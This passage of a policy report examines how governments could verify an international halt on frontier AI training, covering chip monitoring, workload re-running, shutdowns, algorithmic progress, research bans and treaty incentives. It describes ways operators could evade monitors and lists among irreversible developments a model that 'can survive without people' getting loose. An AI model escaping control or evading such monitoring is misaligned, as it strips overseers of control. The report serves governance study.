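Tests on real hardware provide better evidence, though only at the scale of single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector built without examples of that disguise still identified at least 99% of the training. The probe took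 10 million readings a second, so monitoring a whole data centre this way would be much harder.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses counters already built into chips, so its method needs no new equipment. Kimpson and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy, which fell to 43–87% when operators disguised the most difficult workloads. The operator also controls the chips that supply the readings.

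Monitoring with sensors can be easier if the operator declares what it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code once, record the power use of the approved work, and afterwards only check that the pattern stays the same. The inspector would have to see the code again whenever the operator changed it substantially. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the similar problem of checking declared work against the current that feeds a chip.

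Limiting network speed between groups of chips would prevent large-scale training rather than detect it. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between them. To train one model of 100 billion weights across several pods by the usual method, the pods would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after every step. Over a link of one gigabit a second, this would take about 27 minutes, for a step that would otherwise take around a second. The links could still carry text answers to customers, which are tiny by comparison, but might be too slow for images and video.

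This is one of the most practical ideas in the field, because it needs only existing network equipment, cameras and inspections, and inspectors never see the code. But a pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in seven and a half months, so the pods would have to be smaller or the other checks would have to catch such a training run. Training methods that exchange data less often also weaken the limit.

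### Re-running samples of declared work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a record of every job, including the code, the data and regular checkpoints of any model in training. Inspectors pick a few segments at random and run them again. If the result matches the record, the chips probably did what the operator declared. This needs far less computing than the original work, but it requires the owner's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would therefore have to do it in a data centre that both sides trust to report only whether the results match. No centre exists that both the American and the Chinese governments would trust with their companies' best models.

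The inspectors also need to know that the operator did not invent the record afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would calculate a hash of each piece of data entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal their contents. The inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to the trusted centre, where any alteration would show.

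A passive optical splitter copies everything the gateway sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. If an operator had falsified 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of a hidden training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Somebody could still carry out a disk or install a secret transmitter, so the building also needs guards and inspections. Repeating an AI model's calculations exactly is also difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat might hide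 information in the differences.

Even accurate records may not account for everything a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra computation could be innocent, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. But it amounts to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the total that Scher and colleagues would allow for a single run, so inspectors who accepted that explanation without checking it could miss a forbidden run.

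### Security features in chips

Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. The simplest feature shows roughly where a chip is by having a server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres from the server. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined state.

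A more ambitious design puts a second, simpler processor next to the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if somebody forces it open. This processor could log what the chip does, block connections to other chips, or stop the chip when its operating licence runs out. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it might take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such features and still expected good ones to take two to five years.

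If these features worked, governments could control chips without knowing exactly where they were, and hidden data centres would matter much less. The features would also be less intrusive than resident inspectors. But both sides would have to believe that the chip's maker had not built in a secret way to spy on them or switch off their machines. In July 2025, while American politicians were proposing location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. China would probably be just as suspicious of a feature that an American company designed alone, however well it worked.

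### Switching the chips off

If the other methods cannot give enough assurance, a government can power down its chips and let its rivals watch. The draft agreement requires this wherever the technical body that runs the treaty decides that current methods cannot rule out forbidden work, and inspectors must keep confirming that the chips are off. This needs no new technology, and nobody has to see any code. Staff disconnect the main supply and the backup generators, inspectors seal the connections, and a meter shows that the site draws almost no current.

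Switching off all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $1.2 billion a day, or $440 billion a year, if they rent for an average of $2.50 an hour. Some chips are older and cheaper, but the figure leaves out the harm to hospitals, banks and others that use the services. Barnett treats a full shutdown as a last resort because of the high cost. A government could limit the loss by switching off only the sites it cannot verify. If those sites held a tenth of all chips, the loss would still be $44 billion a year, which gives governments a strong reason to pay for better sensors now.

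Chips that are switched off can also be switched back on. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP seven hours after its owner cut the seals, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent to prevent this. Removing essential parts and storing them in another country would delay a restart. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay it by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues are not convinced that the extra safety is worth the loss. Undeclared chips could still be used for training even if every declared chip were switched off.

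### What weapons inspectors have caught and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Continuous monitoring of civilian industry already has a precedent. The IAEA's record also gives some idea of which of the layers above would work.

Inspectors have been good at catching lies about things they were allowed to examine. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 14 years after inspectors detected the problem.

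Inspectors have been much worse at finding undeclared nuclear activities. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha without discovering a large secret enrichment programme, part of which was on the same site. States responded by giving inspectors wider powers. Even so, an exile group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence found the one at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 before the IAEA knew about it.

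Chemical weapons have a similar history. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, including about 1,300 tonnes from Syria. Yet in 2017, after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Syria's declared stock, Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate. Cheating can be far larger without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

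AI inspectors would have one advantage over chemical and nuclear inspectors, because frontier chips come from a handful of factories, whereas many countries can produce chlorine or mine uranium. But forbidden computing leaves no residue. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years later, while a chip that trained an illegal model last month looks the same as any other, and its owner can delete the logs. AI inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, but ten thousand diverted chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

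For undeclared sites, the draft agreement depends heavily on challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a place it finds suspicious. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but apparently no member has ever demanded such an inspection. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia avoided this problem for declared bases by giving each side 18 inspections a year, which it could use without claiming anything was wrong. An AI treaty could give each side a similar yearly quota for any building it chose, declared or not, although the generals who run the most secret buildings would object.

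## Why limits on computing weaken over time, and whether research can be limited too

Seals, meters and inspections can at best show that nobody has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. How much safety this provides depends on how capable a model developers can train within the limit, and that capability rises every year. Researchers find better training methods and assemble better data, so developers can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that keeps dangerous models out of reach today might permit them in a few years, even if everyone complies.

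### How fast the same compute achieves more

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. The simpler way is to pick a level of ability, such as a benchmark score, and compare the first model that reached it with later models that did so using less compute. If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP and another matched it a year later with 10²³, the rate is tenfold a year. The other way is to fit a statistical formula that relates ability to compute and time. Both methods rely on little data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho notes that direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave rates from twofold to 400-fold a year.

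Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which combines different kinds of measurement. The 3 comes from a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, who also helped draft the treaty with the 10²⁴ limit. Scher measured how quickly developers matched earlier models between 2023 and 2025, including by training on those models' output. He calculated a rate for each of several levels of ability, then averaged them using weights he chose himself to get 60. The median rate is 16. One reader objected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3, had exaggerated the result. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Scher's own guess for the following year is lower, at 20, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between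 2 and 200.

Other estimates are mostly lower. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on training runs getting bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM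 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to runs of 10²³ is a very long extrapolation.

If this is right, a halt would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Developers could not use methods that help only in larger runs, and once they had caught up with the best existing models, they would have no stronger ones to learn from. But Ho observes that AI improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute. He thinks this was probably due to better data, which a compute limit would not prevent.

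### What a fixed limit permits after two years

To keep blocking the same models, a limit has to fall as fast as the compute they need. The next table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft treaty would leave undeclared. At the start, such a group would need five years to reach the limit.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Fall in the limit over two years | New limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
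|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 12 hours |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned its training. If the computing needed to match a given model fell 60-fold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek's with a legal run after four months. If it fell 3-fold a year, that would take about 15 months, until December 2026.

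Better chips also make hidden training cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed threefold each year, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall about 15-fold in two years.

A compute limit would still slow AI a great deal. The compute used for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, that has the same effect as 15-fold growth in compute. A limit would reduce this combined growth to 3-fold or less. Governments that wanted only an extra year or two might accept that.

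For a longer halt, governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more people who pose no danger, first in universities and small companies and later at home. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if progress continues. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the 3-fold yearly rate. An approach to AI that needs far less computing could make the limit useless with little warning.

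Barnett concludes that restraining AI for "more than a few months" would probably require some limits on research. This is clearly right if algorithms become 60 times more efficient each year, because the limit on computing would have to halve every two months. If they become 1.6 times more efficient each year, the limit would have to fall only about tenfold in five years, and governments could postpone deciding whether to limit research.

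### What makes AI research visible

Research can be done without a large building, but it leaves traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban. It does not settle exactly what they would ban.

Researchers usually need chips to test their ideas, though often not many. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half the innovations behind the major models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to improve on the most advanced models eventually has to run bigger tests. If the most valuable methods pay off only at scale, inspectors have a better chance of detecting the work.

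There are also few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands could meaningfully advance the frontier. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime and investors withdrew, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, one year's progress would take at least ten years. It would probably slow less, because the people who carried on would concentrate on the most promising ideas.

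### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | rewards for whistleblowers, espionage, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of staff computers, advance review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | checks of training code for new methods, monitoring of what users ask models and what they answer |
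| Spread of models and methods | 3 | stopping the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, secrecy for algorithms and data |

Five of the 28, including the entire last group, would reduce the risk of violations but would not verify anything in the usual sense.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best hope for finding secret projects. The US financial regulator, the SEC, offers a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a secret state laboratory would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

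For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and report only a conclusion, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not see the code. Another check targets methods invented secretly on a few hidden chips. The inventor will want a large data centre to test such a method at scale and make full use of it. If inspectors monitor every large data centre and compare the training code there with a list of known methods, they can block the new method at that point. This check fails if the final training also takes place on hidden chips, which becomes more feasible as the compute needed falls.

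The most intrusive measures could require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, use computers that inspectors monitor, and take lie-detector tests. Scher gives most of these a low priority, and acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie-detector tests to be reliable for screening. But he ranks monitoring software on work devices third of the 12 measures for declared organisations, so his preferred system would still be intrusive.

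Governments could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews, espionage and signed declarations of compliance fairly quickly. Checks on how chips are being used need much more development. For instance, inspectors cannot yet reliably confirm which data a developer used to train a model. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. An AI code reviewer would have to resist attempts to trick it, and inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code.

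### Objections to limiting research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue that capping compute alone lets AI improve through better methods, and that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. American law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it. Even so, ideas are hard to contain. In 1979 the American government used this law to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI methods may be harder to keep secret, since Scher notes that many are small pieces of knowledge.

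Nobody has drawn a clear boundary around dangerous research. Scher and colleagues want a narrow ban that would not affect work such as self-driving cars, though they concede that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. A reviewer looking for dangerous research could easily have approved the transformer, which its inventors presented in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, so that those with approval would not break the rules by accident and anyone who skipped registration would have no excuse. But officials would still have to predict where an idea might lead, which Scher calls inherently difficult.

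Secret state programmes are a bigger problem, because a government that runs one controls the police who would investigate it. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest challenge, since they could both test ideas and run AI systems that generate them. Other countries might notice if many leading researchers stopped publishing or moved to a government site. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, which suggests that a large staff does not guarantee exposure.

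The ban would also weaken if AI took over the research. METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet do this by themselves. If that changed, interviewing a few thousand experts would achieve little, because anyone breaking the ban would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

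Epoch AI's Ho now thinks such an explosion is less likely than he used to, because much past progress seems to have required larger training runs. He still sees about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to fall to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under half an hour.

One response is to ban building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. But a low score would not prove that a model lacked the ability, and the ban would come too late for any model that already had it. Scher also points out that watching AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people, though this helps only on chips that inspectors can reach.

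Finally, a government could use the rules to suppress research or political opponents, as Scher acknowledges. The safeguards he suggests include search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, and interviews overseen by the researcher's own government. That oversight would protect researchers from foreign abuse but might prevent them from speaking freely about a secret programme at home. Scher and colleagues argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater danger of tyranny, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near would have little reason to accept the risk of government abuse in order to avoid that danger.

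### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still impose a halt if they came to want one. He identifies 15 developments that could prevent a halt and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | none | states cannot track existing chips; states cannot track new chips | operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
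| Limits on training | algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, including gains from running models longer | training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | none |
| Dangerous models | someone trains one; someone releases or steals its weights; one that can survive without people gets loose | none | none |
| Politics | none | dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change, such as war between the United States and China | companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

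Five of the 15 developments are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. But even a reversible development can have irreversible consequences. One of the 15 is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett marks eight of the others as developments that could lead directly to it. Two of those eight, defeating the monitoring of chips and refusing inspections, are classed as reversible. If a state refused inspectors and then admitted them a year later, nobody could undo a model that it had trained in the meantime.

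These ratings are judgements of how reversible each development is, not how likely it is. Some are debatable. For example, Barnett rates the spread of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

### Training across many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model without one giant data centre. In distributed training, a developer divides the work among several clusters. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute their own machines. Either could make training harder to detect and shut down.

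Slow connections have traditionally been the obstacle to training one model across several sites. Suppose each site trains a copy of a model with 50 billion weights and has to share about 100 gigabytes of updates. This takes 32 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, the draft treaty's speed limit for links between undeclared groups. Waiting that long after every one-second training step would make training impractically slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. Sharing updates every 500 steps would add about 6% to the training time.

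The treaty forbids training a model across undeclared groups of chips, but inspectors would have to detect it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original rules left a loophole. Each group could stay below the limit of 16 H100s, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI's solution is to limit memory as well as speed. Owners would have to declare any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This mainly affects older chips. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the speed, so the original rule would have allowed about 50 undeclared A100s in one place, while the new one allows 16. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model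 and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, which makes a leak very likely.

That is convincing for the largest models, but a much smaller operation could still break the treaty. Ten undeclared groups of 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, or in a year if slow connections halved their speed. Ten sites are far easier to hide than tens of thousands, and algorithmic progress would make a model trained with that much computing more capable each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise argues that rules on computing have to include ways to detect such networks.

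Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for unusual traffic patterns, although a competent operator might disguise them. Governments could also lower the limit on undeclared groups, but this would mean inspecting more people.

### Chips and weights already in circulation

The evidence on chips supports Barnett's claim that restraint is still possible, because the chips and the factories that make them are still concentrated in a few places. But a hidden project would need only a small fraction of the supply. Epoch AI reports that the American company Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. If 0.1% of that computing power disappeared into one hidden site, the site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

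Chips also spread through smuggling and legal sales. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors accused a technology company's co-founder of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. In May, the US government cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese firms. Legal sales leave records, so chips sold this way are a smaller problem for a later agreement than smuggled ones. But if about a million chips are already impossible to trace, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, part of the opportunity that Barnett wants to preserve may already be gone.

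Released weights are harder to recover than chips, because each download is a complete copy. Even the largest open models, at about one terabyte, would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that MIRI's revised rule allows to go undeclared. The rule might therefore hinder training a new frontier model, but it would not stop someone from secretly running an existing one.

Scher estimates that open developers are perhaps several months behind the frontier. If so, the public could have weights similar to those of the first dangerous model soon after it is built, unless developers stop releasing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that a foreign laboratory could also train a model on an American model's answers and publish it without the original's safeguards. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is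 right that no single government could recall the copies.

None of this proves that a sufficiently dangerous model is already public. Barnett's category is broad: it includes any model that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm or to help build another model that would. Current tests can't rule this out for any published model, though no such catastrophe has occurred. The rating "almost impossible to reverse" is well founded for the release itself, but nobody knows how soon a release would be catastrophic.

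A dangerous model would remain a problem even if its developer never released it. The developer could keep tamper-proof records of every authorised copy, but someone might still reconstruct the weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett therefore thinks that creating a dangerous model should trigger continuous monitoring of the company, but accepts that a copy may have left before the monitoring starts.

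### Keeping the option open

Barnett recommends five steps that governments could take now without committing themselves to a halt.

- Find existing stocks of chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small customers would mostly rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
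- Pay for research into monitoring that can distinguish training from inference and withstand attack by a state.
- Require developers to report their models' abilities, incidents and chip stocks, with protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors.
- Begin exchanging information with rivals, for example on where large data centres are and what unreleased models can do.

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, which is plausible for research and reporting but less so for restricting who may buy chips. Such restrictions would concentrate chips in fewer companies, making them easier to count, but universities and start-ups would depend more on the largest cloud companies. Those companies would also gain political influence, and they are likely to resist restrictions. Barnett's own list of developments that could prevent a halt includes the influence of AI companies.

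MIRI favours a halt, so it has a reason to argue that one is still feasible and that time is running out. But the argument for tracking chips does not depend on MIRI's views about extinction, and a sceptic could accept it while still rejecting a halt. A government that wanted only to enforce export controls or safety tests would need much the same information.

The five steps address hardware more than the developments Barnett considers hardest to reverse. They would not slow algorithmic progress or prevent a company from publishing its model weights. A government could follow all five and still find, when it decided to act, that training a dangerous model took only a few chips.

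## Getting states to agree, comply and stay in

Tracking AI chips and paying for better inspections would keep a halt possible, but governments would still have to agree on one. For as long as the danger lasted, each would have to expect to be better off joining and complying than staying out or cheating. Most draft agreements since 2023 limit compute, but they differ on who decides, how to punish cheating and when the limits end.

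### Five proposals

Miotti (2023) drafts the simplest version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP, a threshold that 16 H100s could reach in under two days. The ban would cover possession and use as well as training, so it would have outlawed models already on sale, such as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

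In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty under which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management above a compute threshold. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would stop projects one at a time instead of setting a fixed ceiling.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allows existing models to stay in use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar cap and works out how it should end, which earlier proposals mostly neglected.

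AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A, describes a slowdown that turns into a halt. In this year-by-year story by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the two governments take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training models, but under a shared limit on ability that rises at the same rate in both countries until the mid-2030s, when it stops at about the level of the most gifted people. Those models then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

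| Proposal | What starts the restriction | Who decides | Who has to join | Response to cheating | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | each state, and later an international agency | any two states | report to the UN Security Council, negotiation | the agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely |
| Scher and colleagues | a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training | a council of the United States and China, with a technical body | those two first, then nearly everyone | sanctions, then disruption of the project | alignment research has a record of success over years, among other conditions |
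| Finke | a compute cap | the parties, on a new organisation's proposal | NATO members and China, by assumption | mainly damage to reputation | after 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| AI Futures Project | a joint decision in the late 2020s | the United States and China | those two, with others as near-voteless observers | each side can destroy the other's computing power | people trust that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040 |

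Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. It would achieve little without the United States and China, yet both could use their Security Council vetoes to block action against themselves. A council of only those two countries could decide much faster. In the MIRI draft, the technical body could also lower a compute limit immediately, for 30 days, unless the council objected. But more than 190 other countries would live under rules they had not written.

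Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, also includes an article on emergencies. Each state would have to develop and regularly test a plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the cap, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. This may be the easiest article in the draft to adopt today, because a government can rehearse a shutdown at home without trusting anyone. But the article does not say how often to test and gives foreign observers no right to watch, so a country could pass its own tests every year without convincing its rivals that its plan works.

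The proposals also differ on the burden of proof. A fixed cap forbids a large training run even if no one has shown it to be dangerous. Under an audit system, auditors must judge each model, and Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of how they should do so. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would plainly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and a co-author would instead require developers to supply evidence of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute says that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so requiring proof of safety today would amount to a ban, while requiring proof of danger would let most projects continue.

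### When cheating pays

Suppose that a secret AI project would gain a government G if nobody discovered it in time, and would cost it S in sanctions and lost trust if somebody did. With p as the chance of discovery, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average. If complying is worth zero, the government does better by complying when

p > G / (G + S)

| Gain from cheating, compared with the penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
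|---|---|
| one ninth as large | 10% |
| equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Each government acts on its own estimate of these quantities. A leader who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world puts an enormous value on G and a lower value on S, because nobody can impose sanctions on a country that has already won. Discovery must also come before the project succeeds, and no inspectorate described so far could promise a 99% chance of discovery under those conditions.

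If the leader believes instead that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, G is negative, and deterring the project requires no inspectors at all. Most governments would probably fall somewhere between these beliefs. Let x be the chance that the project ends in catastrophe, W the value of winning and L the loss from catastrophe. Then

G = (1 − x)W − xL

and the gain disappears once x reaches W / (W + L). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to remove it. If the two are equal in size, the risk has to reach 50%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to act, and this holds for anyone who weighs extinction as heavily as they do.

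However, a government could believe that its rival's scientists are reckless and its own are careful. It would then assign a high x to the rival's project and a low x to its own, and evidence of danger might only lead it to speed up its own work.

Suspicion makes deterrence harder in another way. If there is a chance q that the rival is cheating, and being beaten would cost D, complying is worth −qD instead of zero. Assume that a government's own secret project would protect it from that loss. The required chance of detection becomes

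p > (G + qD) / (G + S)

If G, S and D are equal and q is 20%, the requirement rises from 50% to 60%. Good inspections therefore both deter would-be cheats and reassure governments that might cheat only out of fear.

A secret project is more likely to be detected the longer it takes. If intelligence agencies have a 20% chance of finding it each year, they have an 89% chance over ten years. This matters for Plan A because its designers calculate that a secret project using the 1.5% of existing chips they expect governments to miss would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive lead. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review of the plan, calls the assumptions behind this calculation plausible but uncertain.

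A hidden stock of that size, about 303,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, is more dangerous under a fixed cap than under Plan A, because a cheater can quickly overtake everyone who complies with the cap. Plan A lets legal models keep improving for several years, so a hidden project would have to catch up with them before it gained anything.

Plan A would also require AI companies to publish their methods. Kokotajlo wants transparency about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look*. A company could no longer beat its competitors with a secret algorithm, so it would have less reason to race to find one. But published methods would also help hidden projects and give away much of the American lead.

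### Countries that stay outside

A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team on the weaknesses of partial membership describes several ways a state that has not joined an agreement could damage it, even without building superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor that state. Their companies could move research there, and a few expert researchers who moved there could advance its programme considerably. Its AI firms would have no compliance costs and so could sell cheaper services, which would make companies elsewhere lobby against joining.

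The draft agreement uses inducements and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer countries would get technical and financial help. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of AI services from those countries. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or equip forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

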